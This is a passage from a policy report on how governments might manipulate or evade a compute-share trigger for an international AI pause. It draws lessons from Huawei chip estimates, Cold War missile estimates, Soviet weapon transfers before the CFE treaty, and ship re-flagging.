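Both numbers could be roughly right. Kessler's was for production and Nvidia's was for sales, which might include chips from a large stockpile. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made those chips, and Huawei had obtained them illegally. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, later estimated that China had acquired about 1.25 million of Huawei's two main Ascend chips since early 2024. Nvidia's estimates for 2024 and 2025 total 1.2 to 1.45 million. The periods may not match exactly, but Nvidia's count looks reasonable despite the company's commercial interest.

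Nvidia's critics have a better case against its conclusion that Huawei could "satisfy global AI chip demand". Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. The Wire China cites Epoch AI's finding that Huawei made 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, but that its share was only about 3% after adjusting for performance. A signatory that wanted to make China look strong could truthfully quote the 6%.

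By December 2025 American officials had a very different view of Huawei's prospects, concluding that it could make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. The article also mentions reports that Huawei planned to make 600,000. The administration had just decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports, citing one unnamed source, that Huawei's strength was a reason for the decision.

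The low estimate in June and the high one in December each supported the policy at the time. Both may have been made in good faith, since they cover different years and a company may be able to make more chips than it plans to. If "a few million" means 3 million, it exceeds Huawei's reported plan by 2.4 million chips. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, those extra chips equal about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly two-thirds of its estimate for China's entire stock. If A overstated C's compute by two-thirds in Case 2, C would appear to have 20 units and the signatories' share would fall to 72%, which is low enough to block a pause.

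Independent researchers' estimates agree more closely when they compare computing power instead of chip counts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) estimates that Huawei produced less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 if it made 400,000 chips, and about 5% if it made 800,000. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites public estimates that American firms would produce at least 20 times as much as Chinese firms in 2025 and at least 50 times in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. Feith (2026) gave a Senate committee an estimate of 1% to 2% of American output from the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

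Some of these researchers also have a position to defend. Chris McGuire, who made the Council on Foreign Relations estimate, helped design the export controls and wants to keep them. His figure of 800,000 is a deliberate worst case, double what he considers realistic, and it works against his argument. He publishes both figures with his assumptions, so readers can see how much his caution raises the estimate. Epoch AI has no chips to sell, but it warns that its records don't capture all chip ownership.

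Estimates of China's national total vary more than those of Huawei's output. ChinaTalk estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on how much compute China's AI models need, also came to about 2.8 million, which gives some support to the central figure. That figure is 14% of Epoch AI's world total, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* says that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. Part of the gap is due to ChinaTalk including chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, attributes a figure of roughly 15% to Epoch AI. If every state except China joined a pause with a 90% trigger, the pause would activate if China's share were 5% but not if it were 14%.

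Rented chips are the hardest to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Its author is not aware of any cloud provider that shares the true figure with the public or the US government.

This uncertainty gives A an even easier way to block the pause if the counting rule assigns compute to its user. In Case 2, A could claim that companies from C rent some of the signatories' chips. Those units would move from the signatories' total to C's, while the world total stayed at 100. A could therefore take the signatories' share below 75% by claiming that C rents just over 3 units, without inventing any chips.

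### Checking claims about a rival

A published method would make it harder for A to choose a worst-case figure when it suits. The agreement would also have to specify which point in the range to use. If C's 12 units were as uncertain as ChinaTalk's total for China, the 90% range would run from about 8 to 21. The pause would activate if the parties used 12 but not if they used 21. If the rule called for "the best available estimate", A could argue for 21 on grounds of prudence. Specifying the median would prevent this. In 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief asked for both the largest missile force the Soviets could have and the probable one. The parties to a pause could publish both kinds of estimate for compute and use only the probable one for the trigger.

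Publishing the method has the drawback of showing A which inputs to influence. ChinaTalk's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a single alleged plot. A government could push such an estimate upward by leaking selected cases, even if every case were real.

If the agreement uses the median of several institutes' estimates, no single institute can do much damage. Suppose five institutes put C's compute at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 40 units. The average is 17.2, which would block the pause in Case 2, but the median is 12. A would have to influence three institutes to move the median far.

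This protection is weaker if the estimators all rely on the same evidence. Nvidia's report contained no new modelling of Huawei's capabilities and cited outside research groups and Wall Street firms, according to The Wire China. More reports based on the same sources may add very little. The missile estimates had the same weakness. In August 1960 the agencies chose between projections of 200, 400 and 700 Soviet missiles for mid-1963. All three were too high, and the middle one was more than four times the number of launchers the Soviets had. ChinaTalk's two estimates are more useful together because one starts from chips supplied and the other from chips needed.

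A duty to show evidence would expose poorly supported claims. In early 1960 the Air Force had a long list of suspected Soviet launch sites that it had not shared with the committee responsible for assessing them. The committee demanded the evidence, and its working group reviewed about 95 possible locations. According to Parkinson and Potter, the group could confirm only the known test range. The Air Force was not persuaded and raised its forecast later that year. Such a duty therefore needs an assessor whose decision stands even if the accuser disagrees.

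Congress has less power than that over estimates of Huawei. In December 2025 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) disputed the government's estimate of a few million chips and asked the Commerce Secretary for a briefing by mid-January on the evidence behind the H200 decision. He opposed the sale, so he had a reason to prefer a low figure, but his request was reasonable whichever figure was right.

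Governments will sometimes refuse to show evidence because it would expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. The agreement could exclude from the compute count any claim that a state won't back with evidence, at least privately to a neutral assessor. This would stop A from blocking a pause with an unsupported claim. But if A really had discovered a hidden cluster in C and couldn't reveal how, the cluster would be left out, and the pause might activate while C held more compute than the official count showed.

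The accused state could also have a right to rebut the claim by inviting inspectors. If C wants A and B to stop, it might well use this right to show that it has only 12 units. Inspectors can check a particular building much more easily than they can prove that C has no other chips anywhere. A should therefore have to name the sites where it thinks the extra chips are, or at least explain how it estimated the number.

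But C may choose not to correct the false claim. It may not want foreign inspectors in its data centres, it may want to prevent a pause as much as A does, or it may enjoy looking strong. The September 1961 estimate in the Office of the Historian's collection says that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". Two years earlier, CIA analysts had accepted the Soviet claim that mass production of the missiles had begun.

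Huawei's leaders have both played down and promoted the company's chips. Chinese state media quoted its chief executive as saying that the United States exaggerated Huawei's chip achievements, according to a June 2025 Reuters report cited in the House Select Committee on China's letter. In autumn 2026 Eric Xu, another Huawei leader, said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu relied on data from Huawei, which has a commercial interest in the claim.

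The agreement must therefore say what happens if C refuses an inspection. If refusal counts as confirming A's figure, A and C can block the pause without coordinating, because A can inflate its claim and C can refuse to let anyone check it. A safer rule would keep the independent median unless A produced evidence or C admitted inspectors. C's refusal would then not affect the count, but the pause might start, or fail to start, based on a figure that nobody had checked on site.

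## What happened when the Soviet Union moved and relabelled its weapons before a treaty took effect?

A government can alter a count without reporting a false number, by changing the facts that go into it. The Soviet Union did this while it negotiated the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed on 19 November 1990. Before the signing, it moved more than 57,000 weapons out of the area the treaty would cover. It also reassigned thousands of others to units it claimed were exempt. American officials' suspicion that it had left a further 20,000 to 40,000 items out of its declaration turned out to be mostly wrong.

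### Ceilings inside a zone

Sixteen of the states belonged to NATO and six to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. These limits applied only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, the usual eastern boundary of Europe, so the Soviet Union could keep as many tanks as it liked east of the Urals.

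Each state had 40 months after entry into force to eliminate its surplus, mostly by destroying it. Under the treaty text in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, the surplus was a state's holdings in the zone at signature or at entry into force, whichever was greater, minus its ceiling. Moving tanks east of the Urals, outside the zone, therefore reduced the surplus only if it happened before signature, because the larger, earlier figure still applied to tanks moved afterward. The US government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, acknowledges that equipment outside the zone at signature escaped reduction unless it later came back.

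The talks opened in March 1989. For some twenty months, governments knew where the boundary would run, but nobody had yet taken the count.

### Over the Urals

The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) lists 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces moved east between January 1989 and the treaty's signing, a total of 57,300. About 20,800 went to military units in the eastern Soviet Union. The rest went into storage or served as replacements and spares.

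The table shows how much the Soviet Union's duty to destroy weapons shrank over the same period. The 1988 holdings come from a 1991 report by the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists. The surplus at signature comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, a chapter of an official American history of the treaty, and leaves out the relabelled weapons. The 1988 surplus is the 1988 holdings minus the treaty's ceilings, assuming the same ceilings would have applied.

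| | Held in the zone, July 1988 | Soviet ceiling | Surplus on 1988 holdings | Surplus at signature | Moved east |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 13,150 | 28,430 | 7,575 | 16,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 20,000 | 37,800 | 9,890 | 15,900 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,175 | 29,225 | 763 | 25,000 |

The artillery surplus almost vanished, and the total surplus across the three categories fell by about 77,000 weapons. The transfers equal roughly three-quarters of that fall. The Soviet Union also said it had destroyed or exported 10,900 items and converted 8,900 armoured carriers into a version that the treaty didn't limit.

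None of this was illegal, since no state had signed the treaty yet. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to move its weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had announced large unilateral withdrawals at the United Nations in December 1988, and Eastern European governments wanted Soviet troops out. Soviet officials said they lacked storage west of the Urals and had too few plants to destroy weapons on the treaty's timetable. They were also open about the transfers. General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff, described them at a Pentagon press conference in October 1990, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze sent the American Secretary of State, James Baker, a letter with figures.

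Richard Kerr, the acting head of the CIA, nevertheless compared the move to the "Oklahoma land rush", in which settlers raced one another to claim land. His suspicion and the Soviet explanation can both be right. The Soviet army had to take its tanks out of Hungary, but it could choose where to put them, and the draft treaty gave it a strong reason to move them east of the Urals.

NATO foresaw the problem and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fewer Warsaw Pact Weapons to Be Destroyed*, considered proposing a freeze on weapon levels when the talks began, which would have ruled out transfers from the continent. It dropped the idea partly because a freeze would have kept Soviet forces in Eastern Europe just as pressure was building to remove them, and partly because NATO members wanted to sell or give away their own older weapons. Since 1988 the United States had sent 1,370 tanks from its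 European stocks to Egypt, Gulf states and its own forces in the Gulf. Shortly before signature, the United States proposed counting from September instead, to include several thousand more Soviet weapons, but the final treaty kept the date of signature.

### Tanks in the navy

On 18 November 1990, the day before the treaty was signed, delegations exchanged books of military data in Vienna. According to the official history, the Soviet books showed that the High Command had reassigned three motor rifle divisions (infantry with armoured vehicles) to the naval infantry. It had also created a new kind of naval unit, the coastal defence forces, and equipped it with 813 tanks. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval units, so those units' weapons were exempt from its ceilings and inspections. They also classed the armoured carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated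 the country's land-based nuclear missiles, as internal security equipment.

Sources give several totals for the relabelled weapons because they count different units:

- 3,738 items belonged to the naval infantry and coastal defence forces.
- 5,457 is the Senate committee's total after it adds 1,701 carriers in the Strategic Rocket Forces and 18 vehicles in civil defence.
- "Over 6,000" is the figure at signature in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, a US government document. It includes weapons held by internal security troops and by DOSAAF, a paramilitary training society. The Soviet Union conceded most of these in February 1991, which left almost 5,500 in dispute.
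- 6,289 appears in another chapter of the official history in the Federation of American Scientists archive, and is presumably the exact number behind "over 6,000".

The mandate for the talks had excluded naval forces, which was one point in the Soviet argument's favour. But the treaty's counting rule covered every tank on land in the zone, with a short list of exceptions such as museum pieces, prototypes and weapons awaiting export. Naval ownership was not among the exceptions, and all 21 other states rejected the Soviet reading.

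Relabelling and relocation also reduced the number of inspections, because each state's quota depended on how many sites it declared. The Soviet total fell from about 1,500 sites to fewer than 1,000. Other states could inspect a fifth of them in the first round, so the quota fell from around 300 visits to under 200.

### The weapons that were mostly not missing

American officials told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet data was 20,000 to 40,000 items short, including 6,000 to 11,000 tanks, 12,000 artillery pieces and 3,000 aircraft. The Soviet figures for 1988 and 1990 looked inconsistent. Soviet diplomats replied that the missing items were in Asia or in scrapyards.

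Two documents supported them, according to the history in the Federation of American Scientists archive. Shevardnadze's October letter had already set out the transfers, and its figures matched the data that the Soviet delegation later handed over in Vienna. In January 1991 American intelligence cut its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items. As with the missile gap, the supposed hidden stock shrank to a small fraction of the first claim once analysts had better evidence, but this took about two months rather than four years.

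The Soviet data had gaps, however. The Senate committee heard that the Soviet Union had left out about 800 pieces of ground equipment in the zone that it should have declared, and roughly as many old aircraft that Soviet officials said didn't meet the treaty's definition. Around 3,000 more items reached the east only after the treaty was signed, so they may still have been in the zone on the day of the count. Some observers estimated that as many as 18,000 items were undeclared, which the committee thought nobody would ever be able to confirm. Kerr's best judgement was that the declaration listed what the Soviet military intended to have in the zone by the time the treaty took effect. If so, the Soviet Union had counted some equipment as moved before it left the zone.

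### Seven months without ratification

The treaty had a consultative group for such disputes, but it worked by consensus and had no enforcement powers, so the Soviet Union could block any decision there. The other states' main leverage was to withhold ratification, because the treaty would enter into force ten days after all the states listed in its preamble had ratified it. This report calls that a named-state trigger. On 14 February 1991, when the Soviet Union submitted revised data that still left out the disputed units, Baker announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules," he told the Soviet foreign minister in March.

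The deadlock broke in May, when Gorbachev sent Moiseyev to Washington with new proposals. *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Popadiuk on the President's Meeting* (Popadiuk, 1991) records that Bush restated the Western position to Moiseyev in person. On 14 June the Soviet Union made two separate commitments in Vienna.

The legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) dealt with relabelling. In it, the Soviet government promised to keep its total holdings, including those of its naval units, within the treaty's ceilings, and to eliminate another 3,738 weapons, as many as those units held. From then on, land-based weapons would count towards the ceilings "irrespective of assignment" unless a specific exception applied. In return, the naval units faced only challenge inspections, which a state could refuse if it gave reasonable assurance that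 the site held no treaty weapons. The 1,701 carriers in the Strategic Rocket Forces stayed outside the ceilings under the internal security exemption. American experts accepted this partly because they worried about the safety of Soviet nuclear materials if the country became less stable.

The promise about weapons beyond the Urals was politically, not legally, binding. The Soviet Union said that it would destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces there by the end of 1995. One chapter of the official history calls this pledge legal, but the Senate committee treated it as political. The wording supports the committee's reading, because the drafters used "shall" for legal duties and "will" for political ones, according to the American analysis of the two statements. The 14,500 weapons equalled a quarter of the number moved east, but they didn't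 have to be the ones that had been moved. The Soviet Union also promised not to store the transferred equipment in sets that could quickly return to Europe.

A British minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union would now comply with the limits "in practice" (Hansard (1991)). The wording was careful because Moscow had never given up its interpretation. This bothered several American senators. Joe Biden, Claiborne Pell and Jesse Helms had wanted to make ratification subject to a binding condition that the Soviet Union accept the correct reading of the counting rule, and the committee thought Moscow would most likely have given in. Bush chose the compromise and submitted the treaty in July.

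The Soviet Union broke up that December, and eight successor states had to divide its ceilings and duties. The last two ratified the treaty on 30 October 1992, almost two years after it was signed.

### Late, but done

Russia inherited the pledge on weapons east of the Urals and missed the 1995 deadline. It had destroyed 1,264 tanks, 685 armoured vehicles and 3,453 artillery systems, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Misses Another CFE Deadline*. That was 37% of the pledged total. Russian officials blamed the cost and said the weather had ruined the remaining equipment anyway. The other states agreed to a new deadline of 2000. Under the deal, Russia would leave the tanks' hatches and engine covers open to the weather and let experts examine the tanks before scrapping them.

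Russia needed still more time for the tanks. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* reports that Russia was temporarily allowed to count up to 2,300 armoured vehicles in their place, and that it finished destroying the tanks in June 2003. NATO (2006) confirmed that Russia had fulfilled the obligation on equipment east of the Urals by mid-2003.

The outcome of the legally binding commitment is harder to trace. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine, Complying with CFE, Seeks Withdrawal of Russian Ground Forces* reports that Ukrainian officials said in 1995 they could not eliminate the equipment of Russia's coastal defence division and marine brigade in Crimea. But NATO found in 2006 that every party was within its overall ceilings. Since naval weapons counted towards those ceilings, the commitment's main purpose had probably been met by then, though this doesn't prove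 that Russia and Ukraine carried out all 3,738 reductions.

The Arms Control Association's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* reports that the treaty led to the elimination of more than 72,000 pieces of equipment in total. The treaty was less effective because of the relocation, but still far from worthless.

### What carries over to a pause

A pause trigger would open a longer window for relocation than the CFE treaty did. The Soviet Union had to move its weapons before signature, because the treaty preserved the higher of two counts. A compute-share trigger uses whatever the signatories hold on the day of activation, so a state that wants to change the total can use all the time between signature and activation. An earlier cut-off date would shorten that window, but the abandoned NATO freeze suggests that governments will resist one if it interferes with movements they want for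 other reasons, such as ordinary trade in chips.

Any limit that applies only within a territory gives states a reason to move tanks, or AI clusters, out of it. The CFE states fixed one version of this problem. When Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained their independence in 1991, they stayed outside the treaty, and their land left the treaty zone with several thousand Soviet weapons still on it. In October 1991 the parties agreed that these weapons would continue to count toward the Soviet Union's limits, which in effect replaced counting by location with counting by owner.

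A pause agreement with exemptions would encourage relabelling. Suppose it exempted scientific clusters, leaving them out of both the signatories' total and the world's. The 5,457 disputed items were about 8% of the Soviet Union's ground weapons in the zone. If A reassigned the same share of its compute to science in Case 2, the signatories' share would fall only from 78% to about 77%, and the pause would still activate. To block activation, A would have to relabel as many units as it would otherwise have to hide. Relabelling 8% would be more useful to A after activation, when it could keep training on 3.6 units labelled as scientific. Drafters could make this harder by copying the CFE's counting rule, which included everything by default and listed the exceptions. The Soviet claim about naval tanks failed under that rule, but the claim about carriers in the Strategic Rocket Forces succeeded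 because an exception for internal security already existed.

Withholding ratification worked in 1991 because no state was bound until every state had ratified. Under a compute-share trigger, early joiners give up that leverage. In Case 1, A and B have already accepted the agreement, so if E relabels half its clusters and then joins, neither can delay the pause while they dispute the relabelling. E's remaining 4 units would raise the share to 74/96, or 77%, once the exempt units drop out of the world total, so the pause would start with half of E's compute outside it.

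The threat of refusing to ratify also works only against a government that wants the agreement. Gorbachev did, although some observers thought his High Command was trying to wreck it. A state that relabels its clusters to prevent a pause would welcome a refusal to ratify. The CFE treaty's other safeguard has the same weakness. It let any party withdraw if another built up enough weapons outside the limits to threaten the balance in Europe, but withdrawing from a pause would give a state that opposed the pause what it wanted.

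Delays would be a bigger problem for AI. The dispute held up ratification for about seven months after signature, and the world's AI compute would roughly double in that time at the growth rate Stanford HAI reports. Russia's seven-year delay in destroying old tanks did little harm because they were rusting in Siberia. A cluster that escaped a pause for even one year could outlast the roughly six-month lead Scher and colleagues attribute to the United States.

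The parallel with an AI pause is weakest on the trigger. The CFE treaty set ceilings, and its entry into force depended on ratifications, not on anyone's share of the world's tanks. Moving 57,300 weapons changed how much the Soviet Union had to destroy, but could not by itself start or stop the treaty. The Soviet Union also moved its tanks within its own territory and kept full control of them, whereas a computing cluster moved outside the signatory countries usually comes under another government's laws. The case is good evidence that governments rearrange their assets around a counting rule before it binds them, but it can't show whether they would do so to push a shared total over or under a threshold.

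## What happens if clusters move to countries that have not signed?

When a cluster moves from a signatory to a non-signatory, the signatories' total falls and the non-signatories' total rises by the same amount. In Case 2, A, B and E hold 78 of the world's 100 units. If A's companies send 3 units to D, their share falls to exactly 75%, which still meets the trigger, and sending one more chip takes it below. A would have to hide more than 12 units at home to get the same result. For a threshold t, reaching the threshold by hiding chips takes 1 / (1 − t) times as many units as reaching it by sending them abroad, which is four times as many at 75% and ten times as many at 90%.

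A has nothing to conceal either. Its government doesn't have to order the move. Companies may want foreign sites anyway for cheap power or quick permits, and a government that wants to block a pause can let them go. Based on Stanford HAI's world total, three units would be about 510,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies already use about twice that much compute outside China.

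### Shipping, building, renting and re-registering

A company can ship its chips abroad, build new capacity there, rent a foreign cluster remotely, or transfer a cluster at home to a foreign owner.

A company could probably move a cluster within weeks if a suitable data centre were ready, but otherwise it would have to build one first. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 510,000 would cost around $16 billion. Cargo aircraft could deliver them within days. But Nvidia rates each H100 at up to 700 watts, so together they would draw up to about 360 megawatts before cooling, and few countries have an empty data centre of that size.

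Finke, citing Epoch AI, says the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale would take 12 months. An ordinary project would take longer. Finke also warns that build times could shorten, especially if the agreement restricts data centres small enough to build easily.

Building new capacity abroad lowers the share less per unit than shipping existing chips there, because the signatories keep what they have. A's companies would have to build just over 4 units in D to bring the share below 75%. But at the growth rate Stanford HAI reports, the world adds 10 units in about a month. If fewer than 4.5 of those went to A, B and E, the share would fall below 75% even if no existing chips were moved.

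Renting servers abroad can be even faster, since only data has to move. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with hard drives of training data to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. That November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres. These companies were responding to American export controls, but a company under a pause could do the same.

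Changing a cluster's registered owner takes only paperwork and changes nothing inside the data centre. A's company sells the cluster to a company in D, or transfers it to a subsidiary registered there, and leases it back. How long this takes depends on lawyers and regulators.

### With and without a lapse condition

Suppose the pause has activated in Case 2 and A's companies then ship 4 units to D. That lowers the signatories' share to 74%. If the agreement has a lapse condition, the pause ends, and A, B and E may all resume training on the 74 units they still hold, 41 of which are A's.

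Without a lapse condition, the pause stays in force and A's companies gain only the use of the 4 units in D, if D allows it. To keep training on a large scale, they would have to move far more compute, all of which D's government could seize. That risk makes the tactic less attractive, but if A did so anyway, the pause would lose much of its effect. With 30 units moved, the signatories would hold 48% of the world's compute, and the pause would still bind B and E while A's companies kept training in D.

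Even a move too small to affect the trigger can be dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At half their rated speed, 510,000 H100s would perform that many in a little over an hour. In less than five hours, they would match the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Real training runs don't scale that neatly. Still, A could move exactly 3 units, keep the trigger satisfied at 75%, and have a very capable cluster beyond the inspectors' reach.

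### Who does a cluster belong to?

The counting rule determines which of these moves affects the share. At the start of the table, each state's companies own, operate and use exactly the compute inside that state, so the share is 78% under every rule. In Case 2, one of A's companies relocates 5 units.

| What A's company does | By location | By owner | By operator | By user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
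| Ships 5 units to D, but still owns, runs and uses them | 73% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Builds 5 new units in D, and owns, runs and uses them | 74.3% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Rents 5 of D's existing units | 78% | 78% | 78% | 83% |
| Transfers 5 units at home to an owner in D, but still runs and uses them | 78% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Location is the easiest of the four rules to check, because an inspector can visit a building. But it does not account for renting. A's companies could do all their training on clusters rented in D, and the count would still put the signatories at 78%.

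Counting chips by owner prevents A from lowering the share by shipping its own chips abroad, but A can still lower it by signing a contract to sell them. Counting by owner also misidentifies who controls the chips when the owner is a shell company or a bank that has leased them to someone else.

Counting by operator would credit a state with the data centres its companies run abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the researchers use as a rough proxy for compute. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share was 56% by value. The Chinese share of the total value was 5%, though the researchers think this is too low because information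 about projects in China is scarce.

The choice of rule could decide whether a pause starts. Richardson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 54% of the world's compute capacity is in the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the rest, the American share would rise to about 76% under an operator rule, enough to meet a 75% trigger on its own. This estimate is rough because the 54% covers more than AI chips, the project data ends in 2024, and the sum ignores foreign operators inside the United States. The larger obstacle is that Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for 36% of the investment value. Whoever ran the count would have to find out who controls those data centres or accept a very wide margin of error.

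A user rule would cover rented chips, but it would also let a non-signatory start the pause. In Case 1, A and B hold 70 units and need 75. If C rented 5 of its units cheaply to A's companies, those units would count towards A and activate the pause. C could then end the rentals and train on the chips itself. Users also change from week to week, and a customer can rent through a reseller in another country.

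An agreement could make the duty to pause broader than the trigger. For example, it could count clusters by location for the trigger but forbid signatories' companies to train large models anywhere. Such a ban would have a legal basis, because international law recognises a state's jurisdiction over its nationals abroad, including companies. Both the United States and China already require their companies to hand over certain data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on the company's cooperation and the government's power to enforce its orders. D's government, which hasn't agreed to any pause, might order the same company to keep the cluster running.

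### How ships change flags

Shipping has decades of experience with assets that count towards whichever state registers them. The Hong Kong Convention, which the IMO adopted in 2009, sets safety and environmental rules for scrapping ships. It had a compound trigger with three conditions, according to IMO's *Bangladesh and Liberia trigger entry into force of Convention* (2023):

- At least 15 states had to join.
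- Their fleets had to make up at least 40% of the world's merchant shipping by gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume.
- Their capacity to recycle ships had to equal at least 3% of the gross tonnage of their own combined fleets.

The convention would take effect 24 months after states had met all three conditions, which they did on 26 June 2023, when Bangladesh and Liberia joined. Liberia, one of the largest ship registries, brought the tonnage over 40%, and Bangladesh is one of the largest ship recyclers. The 22 members then held 45.81% of world tonnage (a later IMO explainer, *Recycling of ships and the Hong Kong Convention*, gives 45.91%). Their annual recycling volume was 23.8 million gross tonnes, or 3.31% of their fleets' tonnage. The convention entered into force on 26 June 2025, by which time it had 24 parties with 57.15% of world tonnage, according to IMO (2025).

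Because the recycling condition compared recycling capacity with the members' fleets, a state with many ships and no recycling yards made the condition harder to meet by joining. If the members' fleets had grown from 45.81% to 57.15% of world tonnage without more recycling capacity, the ratio would have dropped from 3.31% to about 2.65%, and the condition would not have been met. Nobody seems to have exploited this. But if, for example, a pause required signatories to have enough inspectors for the compute they held, a state with a lot of compute could block the pause by signing.

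The 40% test counted a ship's tonnage towards the state whose flag it flew, which is often not the owner's state. Almost 73% of the world fleet flies the flag of a country other than that of its beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately profits from the ship, according to a United Nations figure in NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Flags of Convenience*. Greece, Japan and China were among the largest owners in 2018, while Panama, the Marshall Islands and Liberia had by far the largest registries. The Platform, a coalition that campaigns against dangerous shipbreaking, argues that shipowners in effect choose which states can regulate them. The Hong Kong trigger supports that argument, since Liberia could supply the missing tonnage only because so many owners had registered their ships there.

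Owners often change the flag again before scrapping a ship. A shipowner typically sells an old vessel to a cash buyer, a dealer in end-of-life ships. The buyer registers it under a cheap flag for its last voyage and sends it to a beach in South Asia, where workers take it apart. Registries such as those of St Kitts and Nevis and Comoros offer fast, low-cost, short-term registration for this purpose and require no link to the country, not even a shell company.

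The European Union's experience with ship recycling shows how much this weakens a rule. Since the end of 2018, the EU's Ship Recycling Regulation has required owners of EU-flagged ships to use approved recycling yards. According to the Norwegian law firm Thommessen, whether the regulation applies depends on a ship's flag when it is sold for recycling. The European Commission's *Application of Regulation 1257/2013 on ship recycling* (2025) concludes that re-flagging shortly before recycling has considerably undermined the regulation. In 2023 about 13% of the world fleet flew an EU flag, but among ships at the recycling stage the share was below 7%. Part of that gap could reflect differences in fleet age.

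Other counts point the same way:

- Robin des Bois' *Voyage between Worse and Better*, from a French environmental group, found that 100 of 206 ships scrapped in 2023 had changed flag for the last voyage, 36 of them to St Kitts and Nevis.
- Lloyd's List's *End-of-life registries scrap one in six ships* reported that Comoros, St Kitts and Nevis, and Palau had 0.3% of the world's tonnage but just over a fifth of the tonnage scrapped over a decade.
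- NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Most EU ships are being scrapped in South Asia* counted 102 ships that dropped an EU flag shortly before dismantling between 2019 and 2025. The study covered 706 ships, but some of those were EU-owned ships under other flags, so the two numbers don't give a re-flagging rate.

Another 80% figure that appears in discussions of re-flagging is the share of the tonnage scrapped worldwide in 2024 that yards broke up on beaches in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, in conditions NGO Shipbreaking Platform considers substandard. It comes from the Platform's *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2024* (2025). Offshore Energy's *Global ship recycling rules go live with Hong Kong Convention* (2025) describes the use of flags of convenience and then states that as much as 80% of the world's ageing fleet "was scrapped under these conditions" that year. But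 the Platform's figure leaves out old ships that were still sailing, and it doesn't show how many of the scrapped ships had changed flag. By number of ships, the share that went to South Asian yards was lower, at 62% (255 of 409).

Re-flagging is evidence about how owners evade a duty, but there is no sign that they changed flags to push the trigger's 40% test either way. An AI company would find re-flagging harder to copy under a location rule, because it would have to move the chips, but under an owner rule it could do almost exactly what shipowners do.

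The Hong Kong Convention has one defence that the EU regulation lacked. It regulates recycling yards as well as ships, and four of the five countries that do almost all the world's ship recycling had joined by June 2025. A ship can switch to the flag of Comoros, but it will probably still end up in a yard that has to follow the convention. The Platform complains that the convention's standards are weak and allow beaching. The Commission has suggested two ways to strengthen the EU's own rules. One would attach the duty to a ship's beneficial owner instead of its flag, and the other would require a recycling licence for every ship that calls at an EU port. The people it consulted disagreed about both.

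### Stopping transfers before they happen

The web draft from If Anyone Builds It tries to keep chips from leaving. Parties must give its proposed agency at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and may not go ahead unless inspectors have a chance to watch. There is a presumption of approval for transfers between parties and of denial for transfers of chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties. The 120-day deadline for registering clusters also applies to gathering them into declared facilities.

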